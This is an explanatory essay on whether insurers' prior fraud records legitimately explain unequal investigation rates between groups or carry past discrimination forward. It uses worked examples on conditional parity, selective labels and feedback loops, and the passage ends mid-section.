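# Prior fraud history in insurance claim screening: legitimate control or proxy for a protected group

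## How insurers screen claims and what a fraud record is

Claim screening is how an insurer decides whether to pay a claim immediately or check it for fraud. Insurers check only a small share of claims, which they choose partly by the claimant's fraud record, meaning any stored entry that links a person to earlier insurance fraud. Some groups face these checks more often than others. An insurer can argue that the groups' fraud records differ and that this explains the gap. Critics reply that the records may themselves bring race or another protected trait into the decision. Both arguments depend on what happens to a claim and what a fraud record contains.

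Insurance fraud ranges from adding a few items to a genuine claim to "crash for cash" rings, which stage road accidents and claim for passengers who were never in the car. The Insurance Fraud Register's *What is the impact of insurance fraud?* reports that British insurers detect nearly £1 billion of fraud a year and estimates that they miss more than £2.1 billion. Dutch insurers found more than 9,000 cases in 2024 and estimated that they had avoided €95.6 million in losses, according to NL Times' *Dutch insurers detect record 9,000 fraud cases, prevent €96 million in losses* (2025).

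### From filing to payment

When a driver reports a stolen car, a claims handler opens a file and compares the claim with a list of "red flags", facts that suggest fraud. Under the California Department of Insurance's *California-Title 10-SIU requirement*, insurers must keep a written list of red flags for each type of insurance. A red flag may be a pattern across claims, a circumstance of the individual claim, or the "behavior or history" of the person who submits it, so a claimant's past can count from the first look at the file.

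Some insurers screen claims with simple rules. Zalma, a commentator on insurance fraud, says that if a claim has three or more red flags, the handler, a supervisor and the investigation unit should consider looking further. Other insurers use software. *Claim Scoring*, from the American data company Verisk, compares a new claim with more than 1.9 billion earlier ones, draws on civil and criminal records, and picks out claims for further investigation. Insurers can add their own rules to it. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021), by two researchers at the insurer AXA, gives a hypothetical example of a model that lets the company pay legitimate claims promptly and flags doubtful ones, so that those claimants have to answer more questions or send more documents.

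A flagged claim goes to a special investigation unit, which is either a team within the insurer or an outside contractor. In California, the unit must look into every credible referral, including those that software generates, and a single red flag makes a referral credible. The unit can drop the matter if a first review makes it reasonably clear that the flag has an innocent explanation, but it must record why. Otherwise, the investigators go through the file, interview witnesses, search industry databases and write a summary of who misrepresented what and why it matters to the claim. If the facts create a "reasonable belief" that someone may have committed fraud, the insurer must report the case to the state.

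Then the insurer pays or refuses, unless the claimant has given up in the meantime. A refusal can come with other measures against the customer. *Uitspraak 2024 0050* (2024), a ruling by Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, concerns an insurer that concluded a customer had claimed for more water-damaged items than the leaks had spoiled. Acting on its own decision, the insurer refused the claim, cancelled the policy at once, entered the customer in two fraud registers for five years, notified the industry's fraud centre and charged the customer for the investigation.

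*Roadblocks and roundabouts* (2019), a report by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, covers 1.6 million car insurance claims at five insurers. The insurers flagged 4.85% of the claims as suspicious and investigated 1.1%, or 17,587. Of the investigated claims, they paid 71% and declined 4% for fraud and 10% for other reasons; claimants withdrew the remaining 15%. The hit rate, the share of investigated claims in which the insurer established fraud, was thus about 4%, or some 700 claims. The real share of fraud may have been higher, because some of the people who withdrew may have been dishonest. ASIC worried that others were honest and had given up. Withdrawals rose from 10% of claims that ended within 30 days to 36% of those that ran past 360 days, which fits either explanation.

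### What an investigation costs an honest claimant

ASIC also commissioned interviews and an online forum with 52 people whose claims the insurers had investigated and then paid. One man, Dan, waited nine months without a car. He worked nights, so his wife drove him to work at 4:45 pm and picked him up between 1 and 3 am, and she also had to take four children to and from school. Investigators asked people for criminal record checks, bank and loan statements, and lists of everyone they had phoned, and one insurer wanted some customers to annotate each call. Another man sat through six telephone interviews of about an hour each, and the investigator turned up unannounced at his sister's house.

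An investigation could still affect a claimant after the insurer had paid. Sam's insurer investigated his claim and paid it without making a finding of fraud, but then refused to renew his policy. Applicants in Australia have to disclose such a refusal, and the other companies he tried either turned him away or quoted prices he could not afford.

The experiences of 52 people cannot show how common these problems are, and ASIC warns against generalizing from them. Delays are easier to measure, and a quarter of all investigated claims took longer than two months. Insurers pay most of the claims they investigate, so a group with a higher investigation rate (the share of its claims that insurers send for extra fraud checks) will usually also have more members who go through this despite being honest.

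### Grades of fraud record

"Prior fraud" can refer to entries of very different strength. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Suspicion: a red flag, a high score or an investigator's doubt that nobody has resolved.
2. Referral: someone has passed the case on, to an investigation unit, an industry bureau or the state. California's threshold for a report to the state is a belief, with facts behind it, that fraud *may* have happened.
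3. Refused claim: the insurer has decided that the claimant lied, and has declined to pay or cancelled the policy. No outsider has weighed the evidence unless the claimant complains.
4. Settlement or admission: the claimant has compromised with the insurer or has accepted guilt, for instance by taking a police caution. An admission is much better evidence than a settlement, which people may sign just to be done with a dispute.
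5. Civil finding: a court has held, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the person deceived the insurer.
6. Conviction: a criminal court has found guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Few reports of suspected fraud become cases, and fewer end in conviction. In fiscal year 2020–21, the California Department of Insurance received 23,846 reports, opened 1,278 cases, made 610 arrests and obtained 386 convictions, or one conviction for every 62 reports. That ratio is only a rough guide, because some of the convictions must have come from earlier years' reports, but other counts look similar. The department's *Automobile Fraud* lists 12,643 reports and 512 new cases for car insurance in 2021–22, and its *2023 Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioner* lists 359 convicted defendants across all types of insurance.

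The figures show that a suspicion or referral in California seldom reaches a court that could confirm or reject it. They do not show that the other reports were false, because the state's fraud division had only about 236 officers, who could not have pursued all 23,846 reports even if every one had been sound.

### The shared registers

Insurers share information through pooled databases, which differ in the grades of record they hold. The main American one, ISO ClaimSearch, is a database of claims, including honest ones. Its owner, Verisk, says it has more than 1,850 contributors, who supply their own claims data and can search everyone else's in return. Claims staff, investigation units, police and regulators use it. According to Verisk's *Mandatory statutory reporting*, most state fraud bureaus have direct access.

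Police forces get access to the ClaimSearch database through the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), a non-profit organisation that works with insurers to fight fraud. NICB's *Law Enforcement ISO ClaimSearch Access Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) allows officers to search the database when they investigate any crime, not just insurance crime. They may treat the results as "investigative leads only" and should not decide to prosecute on that information alone.

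In Britain, the Insurance Fraud Bureau (IFB), a non-profit body funded by the industry, keeps separate records of confirmed and suspected fraud. Its Insurance Fraud Register covers people whom the industry regards as known fraudsters, and its Intelligence Hub covers suspects. Insurance Age's *IFB launches counter fraud database* reported that the hub launched with eleven insurers. The two services now share a platform from the software company SAS, so members of both can consult both sets of records in one place.

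Insurers themselves make the entries in the Insurance Fraud Register. To enter someone, the insurer must have established dishonesty on the balance of probabilities and at least one listed outcome, such as a refused application or claim, a cancelled policy, an admission, a successful civil action for deceit or a prosecution. It must also have told the person that it refused the claim or ended the policy because of fraud. Entries stay for five years. Other insurers can read them, as can brokers, investigators and defendants' law firms that have joined the bureau. There is no common rule on how readers use an entry, and each insurer sets its own policy.

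The *Protocol Incidentenwaarschuwingssysteem Financiële Instellingen* (2026), from the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars) and its partners, sets out a two-tier system. Every participating bank or insurer keeps an internal incident register, open only to security departments. This register is linked to the External Referral Register, which contains little more than names, addresses and birth dates. Staff at other banks and insurers can query the external register, but they learn only whether there is a match. After a match, the employee must consult the company's own security department, which asks the institution that made the entry about the circumstances and then gives advice. The company may not use the match in a decision before it has that advice.

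An external entry requires that the person's involvement be "sufficiently" established, and it can last up to eight years. Dutch case law, as Kifid's *Uitspraak 2024 0972* (2024) summarises it, sets the bar above a reasonable suspicion of guilt, but a conviction is not necessary. The British and Dutch registers can therefore both take in a person on the strength of a refused claim, if the insurer has good enough evidence of deceit, and neither has to wait for a court. (Data-protection law adds further limits in both countries.)

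An ordinary claims history is different from a fraud record. According to Stichting CIS's *Types of records*, the Dutch insurers' central database keeps every claim for five years, whoever was at fault and whether or not the policy covered the loss. It holds fraud referrals as a separate type of record. Someone who claims for four burst pipes in five years has a long claims history but no fraud record, although a suspicious reader might take the claims as a hint of fraud.

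### Underwriting and claims handling

Insurers consult these databases during underwriting, when they decide whom to insure and at what price, and during claims handling, when they decide whether to check a claim and whether to pay it. British insurers may use the Insurance Fraud Register at the point of sale, at renewal and when a claim comes in. Stichting CIS also describes checks on both applications and claims.

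Underwriters and claims handlers use the same fraud record for different purposes. An underwriter uses it to predict what a customer will cost, and may charge more or refuse cover. By the time of a claim, the insurer has collected premiums and has a contract to honour, and the claims handler has to find out whether a particular loss happened as the claimant describes it. An old fraud record cannot settle that, though it may be a reason to look into the claim. The dispute over unequal investigation rates mostly concerns claims handling, and evidence that would justify a higher premium does not automatically justify a nine-month inquiry.

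### Proxies and the three meanings of "control variable"

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is another variable that carries information about that attribute and can stand in for it in a decision. Postcodes are a common proxy for race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. Even if an insurer deletes race from its data, postcodes still contain a good deal of information about it. If the fraud model then sends more claims from certain postcodes to investigators, people of one race will face more checks.

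The Actuary Magazine's *Addressing Insurance Fraud* (2022) warns that location data could lead insurers to investigate low-income areas more heavily, and likens this to redlining, the old American practice of refusing loans to Black-majority neighbourhoods. The article comes from a company that sells a competing kind of fraud software and so stands to gain from the warning. But Ruf and Detyniecki also make the general point that deleting the protected attribute is not enough when other variables correlate with it.

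It is hard to discuss whether fraud history resembles a postcode in this respect, partly because people use "control variable" in three senses. It may mean a predictor, which is an input the fraud model uses to calculate a score, as criminal records are in Verisk's product. It may also mean a conditioning variable, which an auditor holds constant when comparing groups. The auditor compares the groups' investigation rates separately among claimants with a fraud record and among those without one. If the rates do not differ, the insurer satisfies conditional parity. In the actuaries' "control variable test", here called the proxy test, the control variable is the protected characteristic itself. The analyst adds race, for example, to the model and checks whether the weight on another variable changes. If the weight on fraud history drops sharply, fraud history had been serving partly as a stand-in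 for race.

Prior fraud history can be used both as a predictor of fraud and as a conditioning variable, which is held constant when comparing groups. The dispute is mainly about the second use. Whether a record predicts fraud can be tested with data, at least in principle. But holding the record constant means deciding that any gap it accounts for is not unfair, and a variable can predict fraud quite well without justifying that decision.

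The grade of record also matters here. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest fraud history as a "legitimate attribute" to hold constant. They start with prior convictions, then in the next sentence widen this to an attribute that documents "previous attempts of fraud". An auditor who conditions on convictions relies on the findings of criminal courts, while one who conditions on register entries relies largely on insurers' own decisions about claims they chose to investigate.

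## The case for treating prior fraud as a legitimate explanation

When investigation rates differ between groups overall but not among people with the same fraud record, an insurer can argue that it was responding to what claimants had done, regardless of their group. The AXA researchers Ruf and Detyniecki formalize this argument, calling a legitimate attribute such as fraud history an explaining variable. In their example, overall investigation rates for men and women may differ if their fraud histories do.

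### Demographic and conditional parity

Write I = 1 when the insurer investigates a claim, G for the claimant's group, and R = 1 when the claimant has a fraud record (R = 0 otherwise). Demographic parity requires equal investigation rates overall:

P(I = 1 | G = A) = P(I = 1 | G = B)

The bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of an investigation given that the claimant belongs to group A. Conditional parity requires the same equality separately for people with a record and people without one:

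P(I = 1 | G = A, R = r) = P(I = 1 | G = B, R = r), for r = 0 and r = 1

The second condition has a more general form, which Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) call conditional statistical parity in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They write about judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. If d(X) is the probability of detention for someone with attributes X, g(X) is that person's race and ℓ(X) is the attributes that count as legitimate, the condition is E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]. This means that among defendants with the same legitimate attributes, the average detention rate is the same for every race. Their example of a legitimate attribute is the number of prior convictions.

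Two hypothetical groups file 10,000 claims each, one per person. In both groups, the insurer investigates 50% of claims from people with a record (an entry in an industry register) and 5% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with a record | 200 | 600 |
| Investigated, with a record | 100 | 300 |
| Claimants without a record | 9,800 | 9,400 |
| Investigated, without a record | 490 | 470 |
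| All investigations | 590 | 770 |
| Investigation rate | 5.9% | 7.7% |

The insurer fails demographic parity because group B's rate is nearly a third higher than group A's. But it satisfies conditional parity exactly, so the 9,400 people in group B without a record fare no worse than people in group A without one.

An auditor can also calculate how much of a gap the record explains. The formula in Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, multiplies the difference in how common each kind of record is by the rate that people with that record ought to face:

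explained gap = sum over r of q(r) × [P(R = r | G = B) − P(R = r | G = A)]

The proper rate q(r) is unknown, so the formula uses the average of the two groups' actual rates. This gives 0.50 × (0.06 − 0.02) + 0.05 × (0.94 − 0.98) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, which is the whole gap. If the insurer had investigated 8% of the people in group B who had no record, the gap would have been 4.6 points. The record would have explained only 1.7 of those points, and the insurer would have needed another explanation for the remaining 2.9, which would have come from treating people without a record differently depending on their group.

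The result depends heavily on which kind of record the auditor holds constant. Suppose that one in ten people in the register also has a conviction, and that the auditor holds only convictions constant. Among people without a conviction, the investigation rates are then 5.8% and 7.4%, so nearly all of the gap remains. With the same numbers, holding "previous attempts" constant, as Ruf and Detyniecki's wider proposal allows, can explain the whole gap.

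### The decision tree

Conditional parity is one of many fairness measures, and an insurer needs a reason to choose it. Ruf and Detyniecki offer a decision tree, the Fairness Compass, in which the answers to a series of questions lead to a measure. There are nine decision points:

1. Does a policy require the company to boost a disadvantaged group?
2. If so, should the groups get equal numbers of favourable decisions or equal proportions?
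3. If there is no such policy, should the measure assume that the groups have equal base rates (here, that they commit fraud equally often)?
4. Is the truth about each case available?
5. Are there explaining variables?
6. Could the labels, the outcomes from which the model learns, contain human bias?
7. Does fairness depend more on precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) or on recall (the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags)?
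8. Does the model produce a score or a yes-or-no label?
9. Which type of error matters most?

The company considers explaining variables when it compares overall rates of favourable decisions. It may compare these rates because it assumes equal base rates or because it has no reliable ground truth for counting errors. If it accepts an explaining variable, it is measuring conditional parity; otherwise, it is measuring demographic parity.

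A company with reliable outcomes follows another branch of the tree and compares errors. For this branch, Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that fraud screening might be fair if precision, or the hit rate, were equally high for every group. This can conflict with conditional parity. In the worked example, suppose investigators establish fraud in 10% of the claims they check from people with a record and 3% of those they check from people without one, in both groups. The hit rate is then 4.2% in group A and 5.7% in group B. Ruf and Detyniecki describe their fraud case as a thought experiment and accept that other answers could lead to other measures, so their tree permits the prior-fraud defence but does not require it.

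None of the nine questions covers bias in the explaining variable itself. The sixth covers only labels, and Ruf and Detyniecki recommend correcting biased labels or, if that fails, avoiding measures that rely on them. An insurer's past refusal of a claim may be both a label in the training data and the basis for a register entry, but the tree provides a remedy only for its use as a label.

The third question comes closer, because Ruf and Detyniecki allow for base rates that differ on paper because of flawed data collection or historical discrimination. A company that suspects this may assume equal rates, which leads to the question about explaining variables. It could then use a fraud record as one of those variables, even if the record is three times as common in one group as in the other. If the groups commit fraud equally often, something else must have produced that difference, and critics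 suspect uneven scrutiny in the past. An insurer that wants to rely on the record needs a tenth question, about how its entries got there.

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, raises a broader problem with the tree by taking a bank through it twice. The bank first answers that it wants to improve a disadvantaged group's access to credit, and arrives at demographic parity. But other researchers had found that this measure can lead a bank to offer the group more loans that its members cannot afford, which leaves them worse off. With different answers, the bank reaches a measure that avoids this harm. Buijsman concludes that the tree is useful only to someone who already has good moral reasons for each answer. The same applies to an insurer that answers "yes, prior fraud" at the fifth question.

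With the tree, an insurer does at least record that answer. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, propose that companies share the reasoning behind each choice with the people the system affects. An insurer that followed this advice would have to tell claimants which grade of record it treats as an explanation, and why. AXA itself has promoted the tool in *The Fairness Compass*, where Detyniecki presents it as a guide to "the right kind of fairness for a particular use-case and context".

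### Explainable discrimination

Ruf and Detyniecki take the idea of an explaining variable from Kamiran, Zliobaite and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. (Calders also wrote the foreword to the booklet edition of Ruf and Detyniecki's guide.) The same three researchers had set out the problem in 2011. Earlier methods treated every gap between groups as discrimination and adjusted models until it disappeared. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected that this could create new unfairness. In a dataset that researchers often use to test such methods, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. A model that had to predict the same average salary for both would give men less than women for the same hours. (Hours cannot explain everything in that dataset,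 where men earned almost three times as much.)

Žliobaitė and colleagues' main illustration is a fictitious university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine admits 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, regardless of sex, but 800 of the women apply for medicine and 800 of the men for computer science. The university therefore admits 36% of the men and 24% of the women. In a second version, each programme also favours men by ten percentage points, and the overall gap grows to 22 points. They attribute 12 of these to the choice of programme and call the other 10 "bad discrimination", the only part they think needs removing.

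Similarly, Berkeley's graduate division admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. A study found a small bias in favour of women within departments, but women had tended to apply to the more competitive ones. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, use this case to show that a gap in overall rates can mislead. They add that equal overall rates can also mislead, because unfair treatment in one department may cancel out unfair treatment in another.

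In the insurance version of the argument, the fraud record takes the place of the department. The analogy holds arithmetically, but applicants choose their department, while an insurer writes the register entry. The department is also a plain fact about an application, whereas an entry not backed by a court finding is one party's conclusion about a dispute.

Žliobaitė and colleagues require an explanatory attribute to be related to group membership and to give objective information about the outcome. The law or an expert in the field has to name the attribute, because no one can tell from the data which explanations are acceptable. They doubt, for example, that being a "wife" or "husband" can explain a gap between the sexes, because the words are so close to sex itself. They also assume that the past decisions in the data contain no redlining, meaning no discrimination hidden in other variables.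 An insurer that uses their method makes the same assumption.

Their paper opens with a case in which a large consultancy rejected job candidates over their criminal records. Because the records correlated with race, a court found indirect discrimination. By their account, the court considered a conviction irrelevant to screening the candidates, but did not object to criminal records as such. A defender of fraud records can accept that ruling and still distinguish the two cases. A conviction for insurance fraud concerns the same kind of act that the claims handler is looking for, while a conviction for, say, an old drug offence may reveal little about someone's ability to do office work.

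*Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) contains a closer parallel, an example in which a lender refuses women more often and late repayment of earlier loans explains the difference. For the explanation to hold, late repayment must give objective information about the refusals, and most of the women in question must have repaid late. Fraud records might meet the first condition but would usually fail the second. In the worked example, only 6% of group B have a record, which is enough to explain a gap between averages but would not justify treating the other 94% with suspicion.

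### Scarce investigators, premiums and deterrence

Investigations take a lot of labour, and Ruf and Detyniecki point out that a natural disaster can bring in many claims at once. If an insurer can check only a few hundred, it makes sense to start with those most likely to be fraudulent.

The mathematics that Corbett-Davies and colleagues set out for detention also applies to claims. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, given everything the insurer knows, and let c be the cost of an investigation divided by the saving from catching a fraud. The average net benefit of investigating is proportional to p − c, so the insurer should investigate when p is greater than c. If a check costs £500 and catching a fraud saves £5,000, c is 0.1. The insurer should then check a claimant whose record and other circumstances raise the probability of fraud to 20%, but not one at 2%. Checking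 claimants at 20% also catches ten times as many frauds as checking the same number at 2%. This assumes that the record does raise the probability, which is an empirical question.

The theorem supports a single threshold for everyone, which is not the same as conditional parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under conditional parity may need different thresholds for different groups, even among people with the same record. The two policies give the same result if, at each level of the record, the same share of each group lies above the threshold. An insurer that appeals to efficiency therefore has to show that the groups do not differ in other ways that affect its score. It also has to include the burden on the claimant in c. If it counts only its investigators' wages and ignores nine months without a car, c will be too low and it will investigate too many people.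 The theorem also leaves out long-term effects, such as how current investigations add to the records used in later screening.

Honest customers pay for undetected fraud through their premiums, so they benefit from efficient screening. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) observe in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* that when groups differ in risk, demographic parity in pricing often makes lower-risk customers subsidise higher-risk ones. The same reasoning applies to claims if an insurer has to pass over likely frauds to keep investigation rates equal across groups, though the effect on premiums depends on how many frauds it misses.

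Companies outside insurance also argue this way. In *Multiple Attribute Fairness*, M Y, Ravindran and colleagues (2022) at the software company Adobe study fraud in online payments, where fraud rates differ widely between countries. They argue that equal rejection rates for every country would mean either "allowing lots of fraudsters or declining lots of genuine users". This is a strong objection to demographic parity, but they prefer to keep error rates roughly similar across countries, so that honest customers everywhere face about the same risk of being wrongly flagged, rather than to use prior fraud as an explanation.

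Closer checks after a fraud could also discourage people from trying again. Suppose a claimant would gain £1,000 by padding a claim if it wasn't investigated, but an investigation would always expose the fraud and leave them £3,000 worse off through lost cover and higher premiums. With a 5% chance of investigation, they would gain £800 on average by padding the claim, but with a 50% chance they would lose £1,000. A rule that raises the chance of investigation for people with a fraud record could therefore prevent some repeat frauds, and the prospect of a record could discourage first attempts.

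Deterrence only works if people know about the rule, so it helps that British insurers must give notice before they make a register entry. The entries must also be accurate, because a record deters a first fraud only if honest people can expect not to get one. There is little direct evidence of deterrence. M Y and colleagues suggest that stricter penalties might explain why some countries have less payment fraud, but they do not test this.

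### Why conduct matters to the argument

Efficiency alone can't justify using fraud records, because the same reasoning would let an insurer use ethnicity whenever it improved the hit rate. In *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, Charpentier (2022) recounts how the economist Gary Becker defended racial profiling on the ground that it can catch more offenders per search. Becker conceded that this was "unfair" to the many innocent people in the group, but still considered efficiency the right test. Someone who wants to use fraud records but not ethnicity has to explain how the two differ.

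A fraud record, if correct, concerns something the person did. Charpentier cites the principle that people should not suffer for what they did not choose, and past fraud at least looks like a choice. Fraud records also differ between people in the same group. Ethnic profiling would expose all 10,000 people in group B to extra checks, whereas the insurer in the worked example singles out 600 of them and treats them exactly like the 200 it singles out in group A.

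Removing the gap without regard to the record would mean treating people with the same history differently. The insurer in the example has three simple ways to reach demographic parity:

- It can investigate 180 more people in group A who have no record, which raises their rate from 5% to 6.8%.
- It can cut the rate for people in group B without a record from 5% to 3.1%.
- It can cut the rate for people in group B with a record from 50% to 20%, while those in group A stay at 50%.

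The first option burdens people whose only relevant difference from their counterparts in group B is their group. The third gives known fraudsters an advantage based on their group, assuming the register is right about them. Ritov and colleagues make a similar objection to raw comparisons in policing. They argue that if two groups use cannabis at different rates, a difference in how often police charge them does not by itself show that the police target one of them.

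The strength of the argument depends on which variables an insurer may hold constant. Boonen and colleagues point out that if no variables are permitted, conditional parity is just demographic parity. If every variable is permitted, the insurer need only avoid using the protected characteristic directly. Ritov and colleagues show why that is too weak. When the conditioning variable is a proxy for race, as a postcode can be, the test is "vacuous" because it permits the discrimination it should detect. Boonen and colleagues therefore require a permitted variable to reflect real differences in risk consistently across groups and not to act as a proxy.

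An insurer has an interest in deciding that its own records qualify as a legitimate explanation. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditional parity lets a decision maker "game the system", and recommends that experts in the field or in law decide what counts as legitimate. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports that legal scholars have proposed letting courts decide this case by case.

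## The case that fraud records carry past discrimination forward

Someone has to check a claim before an insurer can record it as fraudulent. If insurers checked one group's claims more often than another's in the past, that group will have more fraud records, even if its members cheated no more often. An insurer that uses those records to decide whom to investigate will repeat the old pattern, and it can do so without knowing anyone's race. Critics therefore object to using fraud records to explain unequal investigation rates, because earlier unequal investigation may have produced those records.

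### Equal conduct, unequal records

In the earlier example, 2% of group A and 6% of group B had a record, and the insurer investigated 50% of people with a record and 5% of the rest. Those figures don't show how often each group had actually committed fraud. Suppose that everyone had made one earlier claim, and that 1,000 of the 10,000 people in each group had cheated on it. Insurers checked 20% of group A's earlier claims and 60% of group B's, picking honest and dishonest claims at the same rate, and every check of a dishonest claim exposed the fraud. This gives 200 records in group A and 600 in group B, the same as in the earlier example.

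| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Past offenders with a record | 200 | 600 |
| Investigated now, with a record | 100 | 300 |
| Investigated now, without a record | 40 | 20 |
| Investigation rate among past offenders | 14% | 32% |

The insurer still satisfies conditional parity, and every record is correct. But a past offender in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A.

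A clean record is also less reliable in group A than in group B. Among people without a record, 8.2% of those in group A are past offenders (800 of 9,800), compared with 4.3% in group B (400 of 9,400). If past offenders are more likely to commit fraud again, people without a record in group B pose less risk than those in group A, yet the insurer checks both equally often.

So far, the insurer investigates the same share of honest people in each group, 5%. That changes if past checks sometimes went wrong. Suppose insurers wrongly recorded fraud against 5% of the honest people they checked. They had checked 1,800 honest people in group A and 5,400 in group B, so 90 and 270 of them now have a false record. The insurer investigates half of these people and 5% of the other honest ones, or about 5.5% of all honest people in group A and 6.4% in group B. The gap is under one percentage point and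 depends on an invented error rate, but each of those 270 people is ten times as likely to be investigated as they should be. Comparing the accuracy of the two groups' records would not reveal the problem, because 31% of the fraud records are false in both groups.

The example assumes very unequal scrutiny in the past, and only data can show whether insurers' scrutiny was ever that unequal. American tax audits show that large gaps can arise even when the selection process does not use race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimated race from names and neighbourhoods because the tax authority does not record it, and found that Black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

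Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Within this group, Black claimants faced more audits than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Elzayn and colleagues trace this largely to a decision to look for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. In their simulations, audits that aimed to recover the most unpaid tax would have selected Black claimants less often than others. Insurers make a comparable choice when they divide their effort between looking for staged accidents and looking for padded repair bills.

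### Selective labels

The tax researchers could compare people with similar conduct because the authority had also audited nearly 72,000 randomly selected taxpayers. Insurers usually have outcomes only for the cases someone chose to check, which are known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that person. Similarly, an insurer that pays a claim without checking it will rarely find out whether it was honest.

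*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes what a model learns from such data. Let Y = 1 if a claim is fraudulent, let X be what the insurer knows about the claim, and let D = 1 if someone decided to investigate it. The insurer wants to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of fraud in any claim with features X. Its data instead give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of fraud in a claim with those features that someone already found suspicious enough to investigate.

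Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007) point out in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims* that insurers fit fraud models to audited claims and then apply them to all incoming ones. Because adjusters audit only a small, carefully chosen minority of claims, a simple model overestimates the risk of fraud. Pinquet and colleagues corrected for this by modelling the decision to audit and the presence of fraud together. Their results were close to those from random auditing, although they varied somewhat with the choice of variables.

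Selective labels can also hide a difference between groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study lenders, who learn whether people repay only if they approve the loan. They prove that a disparity can be zero among the observed cases without being zero in the whole population. For insurance claims, one of their measures would be the share of fraudulent claims that the insurer investigates. This share is always 100% among claims with a known outcome, because the insurer learns the outcome only by investigating. In the worked example, insurers had caught 20% of group A's offenders and 60% of group B's, but their files would show that they had investigated every known offender in both groups.

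An insurer could try to fill the gaps with predictions. If u is the share of a group's claims that nobody checked, and e is the average error of the predictions for those claims, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

estimated difference in fraud rates = true difference + (u_B × e_B − u_A × e_A)

Treating every unchecked claim as honest is a crude prediction of this kind. In the worked example, it underestimates fraud among unchecked claims by ten percentage points in both groups, so e is −0.1. The estimated difference is then 0 + (0.4 × −0.1) − (0.8 × −0.1) = 0.04. This is the four-point gap between the groups' records, which comes entirely from unequal checking.

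Valdrighi and colleagues propose an algorithm that encourages some exploration so that it learns about cases it would otherwise never see. In partly synthetic tests, it was about as fair as an algorithm with access to all the true outcomes. For an insurer, exploration would mean investigating some claims it would normally pay at once, which would burden honest customers.

Without such checks, an insurer's success at finding fraud is weak evidence that it investigates the right claims. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system with data from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters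 most.

### From investigation to record and back

When an insurer uses old records to choose which claims to check, the checks produce new records, which affect the next round of checks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop for a police force with one officer and two neighbourhoods. It represents the crime data as an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and send the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour.

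If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the likely values depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B tends towards 100%. This happens even though the model's officer is unprejudiced and finds crime at its true rate everywhere.

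Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the data wherever the officer is. With the same crime rates and equal weight on reports and discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 46% of the patrols, close to its 48% share of the crime. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, A's share of the patrols falls to 38%. Insurers receive tip-offs, but a company that has paid a padded claim often doesn't know it was cheated, so insurance fraud may resemble the case with few reports.

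The loop is much weaker if an insurer applies one fixed rule to individuals. The version of the worked example without false records shows this, if the same 1,000 people in each group cheat on every claim and old records expire before the next one. Over the next two rounds, the share of offenders with a record falls from 20% to 14% and then 11% in group A, and from 60% to 32% and then 19% in group B. The inequality carries forward but fades, because offenders without a record are still caught at the 5% rate in both groups. It fades more slowly if records last longer. It can grow if the insurer moves its investigators to the postcodes where they have already found the most fraud, which is closer to what the police do in the model.

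### Why holding the record constant can hide discrimination

Including the wrong factor in a comparison can mislead analysts, just as leaving out a relevant one can. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called this included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) repeats his example of the Duke Power Company, which required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. Comparing only employees with the same education would have hidden much of the racial gap in promotions, even though the diploma rule caused it.

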